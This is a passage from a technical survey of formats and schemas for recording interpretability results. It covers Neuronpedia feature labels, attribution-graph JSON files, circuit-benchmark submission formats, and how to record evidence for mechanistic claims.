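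The usual score for a label measures only how well it describes the inputs that activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2025) proposes five scoring methods that need less compute, including one that measures the effects of intervening on the feature. This intervention score identifies features that existing methods miss.

### Neuronpedia and its feature record

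Neuronpedia is the main public store of labels. The site began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). For a time it was also a game in which people competed to explain neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin, who created the site, closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers.

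At the end of November 2026, Neuronpedia listed 43 models and offered more than five terabytes of activations, labels and metadata. Its search covered 50 million features and other vectors. It had just added 8.6 million MLP neurons with 1.3 million labels from the community. This collection covers nine models according to the home page and ten according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*.

The database's rate of growth is unclear. In March 2025 Lin reported 11 models, more than 60 million features and concepts, and more than 50 million labels. The lower figure for search in 2026 probably counts something narrower, because the site has added many dictionaries since Lin's report.

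People who upload attribution graphs can supply their own feature files, for which Neuronpedia publishes a schema.

| Content | Field | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Feature number | `index` | yes |
| Example texts, in named groups | `examples_quantiles` | yes |
| Tokens and activations of each example | `tokens`, `tokens_acts_list` | yes |
| Output tokens that the feature favours most | `top_logits` | no |
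| Output tokens that it suppresses most | `bottom_logits` | no |
| Label, labelling method and score | none | no |
| Source of the example texts | none | no |

Grouping the examples by activation strength is a good idea because it lets readers see weak activations as well as the strongest ones. But the schema allows the list of groups to be empty, so a file containing only the number 4,127 and an empty list would pass validation. The schema also doesn't require as many activations as tokens. The output tokens are listed without numbers, so readers can't tell a strong effect from a negligible one.

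A laboratory could add a label under its own field name, since the schema does not forbid extra fields. In an uploaded graph, the label is in the graph file instead, under the name `clerp`, so anyone who receives only the feature file gets the examples without the label.

Neuronpedia's website shows much more than this schema requires. For example, the page for feature 40378 of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary gives the label, the labelling method, the model that wrote the label, and the source of the text (16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each). Another feature's page lists 24,576 prompts from a different dataset. The sample size matters because a rare feature may have few examples in either sample. One feature on the site is active on 0.006% of tokens, a rate that would give only about 126 examples among the 2.1 million tokens in the smaller sample.

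Neuronpedia also documents its labelling methods. For *np_max-act-logits*, it states that the labelling model receives 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the top ten output tokens, and it links to the exact lines of code in one commit. For *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a modified version of an OpenAI method, it links only to the repository as a whole, so the version of the code is unclear.

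### Why free text is hard to exchange

One group might label a feature "the word blue" and another might label its counterpart "azure and similar colours". A keyword search for "blue" would miss the second label. The wording also depends on the instructions given to the labelling model. In May 2025 Neuronpedia's instructions for its modified OpenAI method called for more concise labels that omitted wording such as "phrases related to". Two labels can therefore differ only because they come from different versions of a prompt.

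Labels also vary in how general they are. When Neuronpedia added a model trained only on Python code, the existing methods produced labels such as "snippets of code", which would fit almost anything in that model. A new method written for Python produced "for loop and its iterable". Units in this model can also need two labels, because their negative activations are meaningful as well as their positive ones. One neuron responded most strongly to the keyword `for` in one direction and to the function `sorted` in the other. Neuronpedia labels the two directions separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses the related problem of neurons that respond to several concepts by having several language-model agents work on the explanation instead of asking for a label once.

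A more serious problem is that some labels describe what activates a feature, while others describe its effect on the output. The label of feature 40378 is "circuit", but "circuit" is also the token whose logit the feature lowers most. Another feature has the label "documentation links and related topics". It suppresses "documentation" and favours "Introduction" and "Installation". There is nothing strange about this, because a word that has just appeared is often unlikely to come next. But someone who strengthened the "circuit" feature to make a model write about circuits might get the opposite result. (These lists estimate the feature's direct effect on the logits, so later layers could still change the outcome.)

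In 2025 Neuronpedia introduced labels of the form "Say _", which describe outputs. If a database stores these in the same field as other labels, its users have to guess which kind they are reading.

Even a label that clearly describes inputs can fail on wider data. The title of a paper by Ronge and colleagues refers to a "coffee" feature that activates on coffins. The two words have little in common except their spelling, so a language model that labels the feature from passages about coffee alone is unlikely to mention coffins. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results using public dictionaries for Llama 3.1. They could extract features and steer with them, but steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to distinguish.

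Ronge and colleagues require an interpretable feature to activate reliably on a concept and to change that concept in the output when manipulated, which is similar to Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature. The usual label is a hypothesis about the first condition and provides no evidence about the second. Ronge and colleagues also point out that two features in a dictionary can be very similar, so two labels that look distinct may not mark a clear distinction.

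### Borrowing an existing ontology

Some researchers match features to existing terms instead of describing them in free text. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) uses terms from the Gene Ontology. The models in this study summarise the activity of a cell's genes as a vector, much as a language model represents a token. Schuster trained sparse autoencoders on these vectors. For one model and a set of human bone marrow cells, 5,318 of the autoencoder's 10,000 features were ever active.

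Schuster's program, scFeatureLens, compares the cells in which a feature is most active (the top 1%) with up to 1,000 cells in which it is inactive. It lists the genes whose predicted activity differs between the two groups, then runs an enrichment analysis on them. This analysis labels each feature with terms that have stable identifiers and definitions.

The terms assigned to a feature can still depend on the type of cell. Before automating the process, Schuster studied one feature that followed the development of red blood cells. Increasing the feature's activation in four cell types gave a different set of genes and terms for each, although the terms overlapped strongly in meaning and often concerned ion balance or gas transport. A record of a feature's terms should therefore state which cells were used to find them.

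The method works only because curators had already annotated the genes, and it presumably inherits the biases in their annotations. Nobody has annotated the passages in a language model's training set in the same way.

Image models come closer. The 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, belong to WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. A Pembroke corgi is a kind of corgi, which is a kind of dog. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested whether features correspond to the broader categories. If $C_k$ is the set of classes that activate feature $k$, and $h_k$ is the narrowest category containing all of them, the feature's coverage is

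$$\text{coverage}(C_k) = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|},$$

where $L(h_k)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category. A feature that responds to every class of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1. A second measure, the average number of steps from the classes up to $h_k$, shows how abstract the category is.

Coverage has two weaknesses, which Olson and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that responds to a single class always scores 1, and one stray class can sharply lower a high score. Suppose a feature responds to all five classes in a category and also to teapots. If the narrowest category containing all six classes has 900 classes, coverage falls from 1 to $6/900$, or about 0.007.

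Across all layers of the image model DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 dictionary features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original units. In one late layer, 90 features each exactly matched a category of several classes, including woodwind instruments and warships. The dictionaries recovered some of WordNet's categories, but the 479 features are only about 0.1% of the total. Many of the others may represent textures, shapes or parts of objects, for which a hierarchy of ImageNet classes has no terms.

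### Manifestation Units

The Manifestation Unit is the most complete proposal so far for a structured record. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues designed it to organise the statistics that researchers already compute about parts of a model (*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). The examples in the table come from a model that compresses photographs of faces into 512 dimensions.

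| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E, entity | a readable identifier | Dimension 63 |
| S, semantics | the strongest associations with a fixed list of concepts | wearing lipstick, correlation 0.303 |
| R, relations | components with correlated activations | dimensions 320, 241 and 310 |
| D, dynamics | other measurements | variance 0.0174 |
| G, guidance | settings for an intervention | change by two standard deviations |
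| T, attention | measurements of an attention head | none, as T is only for transformers |

A program fills in the fields and turns them into short documents. If a question names a component, the retrieval system looks for an exact match. For other questions, it uses semantic search, which represents texts as vectors and finds those with similar meanings, even if the words differ.

Chouman and colleagues asked 50 questions about the face model and 50 about a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They measured precision, the percentage of the top five results that were relevant.

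| System | Face model | Photograph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.6% | 96.8% |
| Exact matching of identifiers only | 62.4% | 71.2% |
| Text search over the same statistics | 18.0% | 20.4% |
| Full system without exact matching | 4.8% | 26.0% |
| Search over ordinary prose | 3.7% | 2.8% |

Much of the gap between the full system and text search depends on recognising identifiers, so it is weaker support for structured records than it appears. Of every 50 questions, 20 were about a named component, such as "What does dimension 47 encode?" An ordinary database can answer these by looking up the number.

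The answer keys are a bigger problem, because a program built them from the stored units. For the question "Which dimensions relate to smiling?", the correct answers were the dimensions whose S field listed smiling among its top associations. For questions about relations, the answers came from the R field. High precision therefore shows only that the system can find what is in its own database, and the dimensions it returns may have nothing to do with smiling.

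Chouman and colleagues reply that the text-search baseline had the same statistics and still did badly. This is a fair point about how the systems differ, but the full system also had the advantage of searching the fields that defined the answers. The comparison with prose is less fair because several numbers in the paper's sample of the prose version are cut off at the decimal point, leaving a correlation of "0."

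Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. A question about one component has only one relevant unit, so its precision in the top five could not exceed 20% by the paper's definition. The paper reports 95% and 100% for such questions, presumably because the evaluation counted several documents about one component as separate hits. With semantic search alone, the paper reports 78% precision on the face model for the 15 questions about concepts. Those questions alone should bring the average over all 50 to at least 23%, but the reported average is 4.8%.

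### Which fields helped on GPT-2

The test on GPT-2 small is more informative because its correct answers came from earlier research. The system had to find seven attention heads that help the model complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. When it used only the S and R fields, the 30 heads it retrieved included an average of 41% of these seven.

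As a control, Chouman and colleagues divided the same text about each head into two random groups instead of S and R. These random partitions found 20–22% of the known heads, which is about what chance would give, since 30 heads are 21% of the model's 144. This suggests that fields help only when they are sensible. However, a table in the appendix gives the random average as 30%, which would make the advantage of sensible fields much smaller, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

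Adding more fields made retrieval worse. With all six, the system found just under 20% of the known heads, no better than chance. Chouman and colleagues conclude that S and R form the useful core, G adds nothing to them, and E and D interfere. It is uncertain whether even S is needed, because in another table R alone found three of the seven heads (43%). A record can still include identifiers and measurements, but they should not be mixed into the text for semantic search.

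The choice of vocabulary for S mattered a lot. The first version used 48 linguistic concepts, such as nouns and punctuation, and correctly described only 3 of 16 heads with known roles. Chouman and colleagues replaced it with four concepts about where a head directs its attention, which raised the number to 13. Evidently, a vocabulary has to suit the kind of component it describes. But one of the four concepts was attention to the indirect object, which is the name the model has to produce in the test sentences, and the 16 heads included some from the same circuit. The later retrieval test was therefore not fully independent of the choice of vocabulary.

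Retrieving a head's record is also weak evidence that the head matters. In a patching test, the top seven retrieved heads accounted for about 4% of the model's preference for the right name, compared with about 5% for random heads and 12% for the seven known heads.

Results on the photograph classifier were better, and they show an advantage of structured labels. Filter 81 responds to dogs with a score of 0.92 and to cats with a score of 0.31. A search for filters associated with cats would find it, but amplifying it makes the network more likely to classify an image as a dog. Because S is a ranked list, the system can limit its selection to filters whose top class is "cat". With this rule, amplifying eight filters changed the network's answer to the intended class in 76% of trials, compared with 59% without the rule and 7% for random filters.

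The paper's formula for these scores does not depend on the class, so it would give filter 81 the same score for dogs and cats. Another laboratory that wanted to fill in the S field would have to guess the correct formula. A schema that standardises a field's name also has to define how to calculate its value.

All three models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the units describe dimensions, filters and attention heads, not features from a dictionary. Chouman and colleagues suggest putting dictionary labels in the S field for larger models, but they did not test this. Such labels would bring back the problems of free text unless they used a fixed vocabulary.

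### Fixed terms or free text with search

Semantic search reduces the need for a shared vocabulary, because it can match "azure" with "blue" even if no one has agreed on a term. Neuronpedia already offers it, and also lets users find the features that their own text activates, which does not require labels. Paulo and colleagues compared the meanings of labels to measure how similar separately trained dictionaries are, and found that dictionaries for nearby layers of the residual stream are highly similar.

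Search works well for finding a few features to examine, because a person can read the results and discard the wrong ones. It is less suitable for counting. To compare the number of colour features in two dictionaries, a program needs a rule for which features belong in that category. Enrichment analysis also needs such a rule. Semantic similarity can also miss important distinctions, since "activates on blue" and "suppresses blue" are similar texts with very different meanings.

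A fixed vocabulary can mislead people because some term always ranks first, even when its association with the feature is weak. The record for dimension 63 includes the claim that it "primarily encodes" wearing lipstick, but a correlation of 0.303 accounts for only about 9% of the variance. The dimension also correlates strongly with 368 others. A vocabulary for features would need a minimum strength for each association and an option for "no suitable term". Judging by Olson and colleagues' results, that option might apply to most features at first.

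Combining free-text labels with terms from a shared vocabulary seems best. The blue feature could keep its free-text label and also have the term "colour word" in a field for inputs. A separate field for effects would stay empty until someone had tested an intervention. Each entry would name the method that produced it and the texts used to score it. Researchers could then search the labels for anything unusual and use the terms for counting. The vocabulary could start with a small set of broad terms. The Gene Ontology publishes similar subsets of its terms for people who want an overview of a genome.

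Language models could help write such a vocabulary, but their errors can be hard to notice. Aleksander and colleagues report that the Gene Ontology Consortium and several other ontology projects took part in an evaluation of language models that drafted new terms. Some definitions were plausible but subtly incorrect, and only the more expert curators noticed. The consortium has since deployed a newer agent that researches terms and checks its changes with validation software, and is still evaluating the results. Validation software is unlikely to catch a well-formed definition with the wrong meaning.

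Feature labels carry the same risk on a much larger scale. An expert who spent one minute on each of 50 million labels would need more than 400 working years. Experts could realistically review the definitions of a few thousand terms. They could also check a random sample of labels from each dictionary and publish the error rate.

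## Formats for circuits and attribution graphs

A record of a circuit has to describe both its parts and the connections between them. The main public format is a JSON schema for attribution graphs, which Neuronpedia released in June 2025. According to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), Neuronpedia based the schema on Anthropic's original data formats.

### How researchers compute and prune a graph

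*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, producing a "replacement model" that computes with features instead of neurons. The replacement model only approximates the original. The best one for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

To study a single prompt, they correct the replacement model. They add an error term for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Because the features now affect each other linearly, one number describes each direct effect:

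$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target, summed over every path through attention heads and the residual stream. The sum of a feature's incoming links, $h_t$, equals its activation if the sum exceeds the feature's threshold. Each node in the graph is a feature, a token embedding, an error term or an output logit.

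The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. A pruning program therefore keeps the nodes and links that most influence the logits, directly or indirectly. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

With attention frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why it moved. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects the attention patterns.

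### The schema, field by field

A valid file must have four parts, listed here with the fields that Neuronpedia requires in each.

| Part | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| `metadata` | `slug` (a short name), `scan` (the model), `prompt`, `prompt_tokens` | source of the features, creator, software, generation settings, pruning thresholds |
| `nodes` | `node_id`, `feature`, `layer`, `ctx_idx` (position), `feature_type`, `jsNodeId`, `clerp` (label) | `influence`, `activation` |
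| `links` | `source`, `target`, `weight` | none |
| `qParams` (saved view) | none | pinned nodes, groups of nodes, display settings |

The file below would pass validation. The model and values are invented. In this example, the blue feature from earlier sections helps the model complete "As blue as the" with "sky".

```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "slug": "as-blue-as",
    "scan": "example-model",
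    "prompt": "As blue as the",
    "prompt_tokens": ["As", " blue", " as", " the"]
  },
  "qParams": {},
  "nodes": [
    {"node_id": "E_1", "feature": null, "layer": "E", "ctx_idx": 1,
     "feature_type": "embedding", "jsNodeId": "E_1", "clerp": "blue"},
    {"node_id": "err_5_1", "feature": null, "layer": 5, "ctx_idx": 1,
     "feature_type": "mlp reconstruction error",
     "jsNodeId": "err_5_1", "clerp": ""},
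    {"node_id": "12_4127_1", "feature": 8571857, "layer": 12, "ctx_idx": 1,
     "feature_type": "cross layer transcoder",
     "jsNodeId": "12_4127_1", "clerp": "the word blue"},
    {"node_id": "out_3", "feature": null, "layer": "out", "ctx_idx": 3,
     "feature_type": "logit", "jsNodeId": "out_3", "clerp": "sky"}
  ],
  "links": [
    {"source": "E_1", "target": "12_4127_1", "weight": 6.0},
    {"source": "err_5_1", "target": "12_4127_1", "weight": 2.0},
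    {"source": "12_4127_1", "target": "out_3", "weight": 1.5},
    {"source": "E_1", "target": "out_3", "weight": 0.5}
  ]
}
```

The two links into the blue feature add up to 8, its activation on "blue". A quarter of that comes from an error node, so the graph can't explain that part. The link from the feature to the logit for "sky" has a weight of 1.5, so removing the feature should lower that logit by 1.5. Someone could test this prediction on the original model.

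Validation catches missing fields but little else. The schema does not check that a link's source and target exist, and a file with no nodes or links would pass.

### What a valid file can leave out

Nobody could reproduce the example from the file alone. The file does not identify the dictionary, the software or the pruning thresholds, although the schema has optional fields for all three. The schema has no field for the model's commit, the tokenizer or the numerical precision, though it has one for the batch size, which should affect only rounding. Researchers can add their own keys to the generation settings, but other people's software won't recognize them.

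Pruning thresholds matter because a missing link may mean either a weak connection or a strict threshold. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports about 585 features per graph at a node threshold of 0.7, but only 40 to 80 at 0.4. The link threshold is 0.95 in the circuit-tracer paper's sample code and 0.98 by default in version 0.5.0 of the package.

Even the software's name can be ambiguous. Hanna and colleagues give the library's repository as `safety-research/circuit-tracer`, but the library's package page shows that version 0.5.0 came from a different repository, `Caerii/circuit-tracer`.

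One of the paper's examples shows why the dictionary should be a required field. Hanna and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They report using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs, with 2.5 million features in total, or nearly 100,000 per layer. But the graph they link to was probably made with a different dictionary. None of its pinned features has a number above 15,589, which would be very unlikely with so large a dictionary but fits the Gemma Scope transcoders, which have 16,384 features per layer. The graph also places feature 5943 of layer 21 in a group about capital cities, and Lin reports the label "cities" for the Gemma Scope feature with that number.

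The graph's web address includes the model, the graph's name and a pruning threshold, but not the dictionary. It also includes the human interpretation, which consists of 26 pinned nodes, 19 of them in five named groups called supernodes. A supernode is a set of features that a researcher treats as one step, such as "Texas". In a graph file, the interpretation goes in the saved view, which may be empty, so a valid file could omit the circuit that the researcher found. The schema defines `supernodes` as a list but does not specify what an entry should contain.

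### A version number that has not changed

Attribution graphs have gained new kinds of content since 2025. The research group OpenMOSS extended the method with sparse features for attention, called LORSA (low-rank sparse attention). In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

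The new graphs help with the problem of frozen attention by showing why a LORSA feature attends from one position to another. Sometimes the cause is a pair of features, one at each position. A link with one source and one target cannot record the pair as a joint cause, so the file must store it elsewhere.

The schema is still at version 1.0.0. It can accommodate the new graphs because `feature_type` accepts any text and files may contain extra fields. But a program written for the original four kinds of node gets no warning that a fifth exists, and might count attention features as MLP features. Raising the version number would not be enough to prevent this, because the schema does not require files to state which version they follow.

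### Who uses the format

The circuit-tracer library can save a full graph in its own file type and write a pruned version as JSON. Users can open the JSON in Anthropic's viewer on their own computers or through Neuronpedia. Researchers who do not use circuit-tracer can also upload graphs to Neuronpedia. Early examples included Goodfire's graph of GPT-2 small and EleutherAI's graph of Gelu-4L, a small model. Neuronpedia also displays Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public.

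A tool by Michael Kenney is better evidence that the format works. Lin and colleagues report that the tool loads any Neuronpedia-compatible graph and searches for small recurring patterns of links, a method from systems biology. Kenney could build on graphs that other people had already made, which is one of the main purposes of a shared format.

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published joint results on attribution graphs. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes how four teams divided the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder. Cross-layer transcoders generally outperformed those that work on one layer at a time. The collaboration also released cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs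 on Neuronpedia.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the groups reproduced many of Anthropic's findings in small open models. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, Gemma 2 2B went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but also directly from Dallas to Austin. It is hard to tell how much the schema contributed to these reproductions, because the groups also shared code, dictionaries and a website.

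The collaboration also found serious limits. In many graphs, error nodes were so common that researchers couldn't trace the important circuits. Transcoders can also break up geometric structures, and a better file format can't restore structure that the dictionary has discarded. For example, other research suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of addition show features that look up particular combinations of inputs.

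### Records for a whole task

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Other formats describe the parts that a model uses for a whole task.

CircuitKIT, a library that connects thirteen methods for finding circuits with programs that test and use them, includes a format for circuits. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed the format because earlier methods came in separate repositories with incompatible files. Every method in CircuitKIT produces a record called CircuitScores, so a program that prunes a model can use a circuit from any of them.

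BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) sets out a simpler format for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Participants submit a folder for each combination of task and model, such as `ioi_gpt2`. Each folder contains either one file with a score for every node or link, or nine files that each list the members of one circuit. The nine circuits may include at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's links, respectively.

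| | Attribution graph | CircuitScores | MIB submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | one prompt | one task | one task |
| Usual parts | features, tokens, errors, logits | attention heads and MLPs, or their neurons | attention heads and MLPs |
| Method and settings | optional | included | not in the required files |
| Test results | no field | separate report | computed by the organisers |

The benchmark does not need details of the method because the organisers test every circuit themselves on private data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The format suits a competition, but someone who found one of these files a year later would not know how its author had chosen the scores. The folder names are also imprecise. According to the paper's model list, the `llama3` in `arc-easy_llama3`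 refers to Llama 3.1 8B.

CircuitScores includes the algorithm, and it should, because Seth and colleagues' own results show that different algorithms can find different circuits for the same model and task. They ran six algorithms on the name-completion task for GPT-2 small, for which earlier researchers had identified 15 attention heads. Three related algorithms each found 60–67% of these heads. A fourth, CD-T, found none of them, and 12 of its top 15 components were MLPs, yet its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness.

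The meaning of "MLP neuron" in CircuitKIT also depends on the configuration. By default, the term refers to one dimension of the vector that the MLP reads and writes. Another setting uses the MLP's inner units, which most researchers would call neurons. Two records could therefore both have the granularity "neuron" but contain scores for different things.

A general circuit format would need to allow parts of several sizes and record which kind each circuit uses. Some methods already work at more than one scale. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that RelP, a scoring method, worked well both on finer-grained parts and on a benchmark's links between large components.

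### From a feature graph to a set of attention heads

To compare the Dallas graph with a task-level circuit made of attention heads and MLPs, one could replace each feature with the MLP in its layer. MLPs 7 and 16 would then each have to represent two steps, because the "Texas" group has features in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20, and the group for capital cities has features in layers 7, 16, 17 and 21.

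Features let researchers test the steps separately. When Lin suppressed the "capital" group on a similar prompt, the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" group, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Ablating all of MLP 16 would interfere with both steps. The conversion is even less clear for cross-layer transcoders, because one feature can contribute to several MLPs.

Attention heads are harder still, because an ordinary attribution graph has no nodes for them. In the small example, the blue feature is at position 1 and the logit is at position 3. Only attention can carry information between positions, so the link must involve at least one head. But the weight of 1.5 is a total over all the paths, and the file does not record which heads they pass through. Finding out would require the original model and dictionary.

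The last step is to combine results from many prompts. A model might use the same heads to complete "As blue as the" with "sky" and "As white as the" with "snow". A task-level set of heads would then be the same for both prompts, even though the colour features differ. The set also omits the token positions, the labels and the share of the result that came from error nodes, so nobody could rebuild the original graphs from it.

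Hanna and colleagues note that researchers still don't know how to combine graphs for individual prompts into a coherent mechanism for a task. Until they do, a task-level record should reference the prompt-level graphs it summarizes, so that readers can check what it leaves out.

### Automatic annotation

Fully annotating an attribution graph by hand can take one or two hours. Patel and colleagues automated the grouping of features with GPT-5 mini, a language model, which cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. Their program first labels each feature. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features to groups in batches, and merges or removes groups.

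The results were compared with 15 human-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group of features and tried to pick out which of ten candidate features belonged to the group. In another, it had to find which five of ten texts activated features in the group.

| Who made the groups | Correct features | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Program, using the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
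| Program, using all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test may be unfair to people. Its wrong answers were features that the annotator had left ungrouped, and people grouped only about 34 features per graph. If someone grouped a few Texas features and ignored the rest, the ignored ones could appear as wrong answers. The program grouped many more features when it saw them all, so fewer similar features were left ungrouped. The second test, where people and the program scored about the same, has a similar weakness.

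Results on capital cities are more convincing, because the intermediate step was known in advance. The program found the right state or country in 97 of 100 prompts. Suppressing the corresponding group of features made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. Patel and colleagues then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had another model choose ten for human review. Two of the ten were interesting. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The program also ignores the positions of features and the links between them.

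Another approach, described in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, groups a graph's features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. This uses more information than the features' labels alone, but it requires further runs of the model.

These methods could soon produce far more annotations than people have written. Neuronpedia's schema has no field for who or what wrote a label or formed a group, and its `creator_name` field records only who generated the graph. Unless annotators add this information themselves, users cannot separate human annotations from automatic ones, or remove those made by a program that later proves unreliable.

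### Evidence on every link

The Gene Ontology has a format for causal models of this kind, the GO-CAM (GO Causal Activity Model). It links the activities of several gene products with causal relations, which state how each activity affects the next. Every element has supporting evidence. Aleksander and colleagues report that a single assertion can have several pieces of evidence, which may make its reliability easier to judge.

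Trained curators had built 1,571 of these pathways by July 2025, nearly five times as many as three years earlier. The 907 human models contain 1,606 distinct gene products, equal to only about 8% of the number of human protein-coding genes, while 84% of those genes have at least one annotation in the consortium's reviewed human set. Causal models evidently take much more work than single annotations.

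Shared formats also make new kinds of analysis possible. PomBase, the fission yeast database, joined its pathway models into one large network. This revealed genes that the yeast can live without, even though their pathways appear essential. It also revealed steps for which biologists know the activity but not the protein responsible. A network of circuits might similarly show where error nodes carry most of the influence, and therefore where a better dictionary would help most.

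In an attribution graph, the weight of a link is exact for the corrected replacement model, but only a hypothesis about the original one. Ameisen and colleagues tested such hypotheses by changing features in the original model. The effects generally matched the graphs, with some deviations. The schema has no field for these results, so a link that passed a test looks the same as one that failed or that nobody tested.

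Testing tens of thousands of links would be impractical, but supernodes make it manageable. The five supernodes in the Dallas graph allow at most 20 directed links between them. A small file accompanying the graph could list these links, as illustrated below.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and target | "Texas" group, "capital cities" group |
| Relation | increases |
| Evidence from the graph | sum of the link weights, with the graph and dictionary versions |
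| Evidence from intervention | change in the target's activation when the source is suppressed |
| Prompts tested | exact text of each, including any where the test failed |

Hanna and colleagues' experiment shows what the last two fields would add. They reversed and strengthened the "Texas" features and amplified features for California. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.30. This is good evidence that the features affect the answer, but it does not show that "Texas" acts through the "capital cities" group. To test that link, they would also need to report how the capital-city features changed. Their library already returns the new activations after an intervention, so this would take little extra work.

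The prompt needs its own field because the experiment may have used a different prompt from the graph. The linked graph is for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the heading above the probabilities gives the prompt as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The model probably handles both similarly, but a reader can't confirm that from a graph of only one.

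## Recording the evidence behind a claim

Identifiers, files and vocabularies make a claim readable, but other researchers also need to know why they should believe it. Readers of two peer-reviewed papers on the same small neural network faced this problem. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the network does something quite different.

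### One network, two explanations

The network has a single hidden layer and learns to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them, $a$ and $b$, and must output $ab$, the permutation that results from applying one after the other.

Mathematicians can represent each permutation $g$ by a matrix $\rho(g)$ so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit based on

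$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $c$ is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

Stander and colleagues proposed that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as the 24 permutations that send object 1 to position 5. Each neuron adds a number that depends on $a$ to a number that depends on $b$. The two cancel when $ab$ belongs to one particular coset, so if the neuron is active, $ab$ is not in that coset. With 25 such cosets, one for each pairing of an object with a position, the network can identify any permutation.

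Both groups supported their explanations with ablations. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the main matrix product, the network's loss (its error score) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks and removed the neurons that did not follow cosets, which left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted the coset explanation equally well. They could not reproduce the rest, and found no matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number.

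*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that each earlier paper had correctly described individual neurons but had not fully explained how they work together. In the 2024 account, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, and the network has a neuron for each pair of vectors. This explains both the matrix patterns and the cosets.

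To test the explanations, they turned each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, without trying every input. On 100 new networks, the program based on the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others, many of which did not fit the explanation. A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program's assumptions may be too pessimistic.

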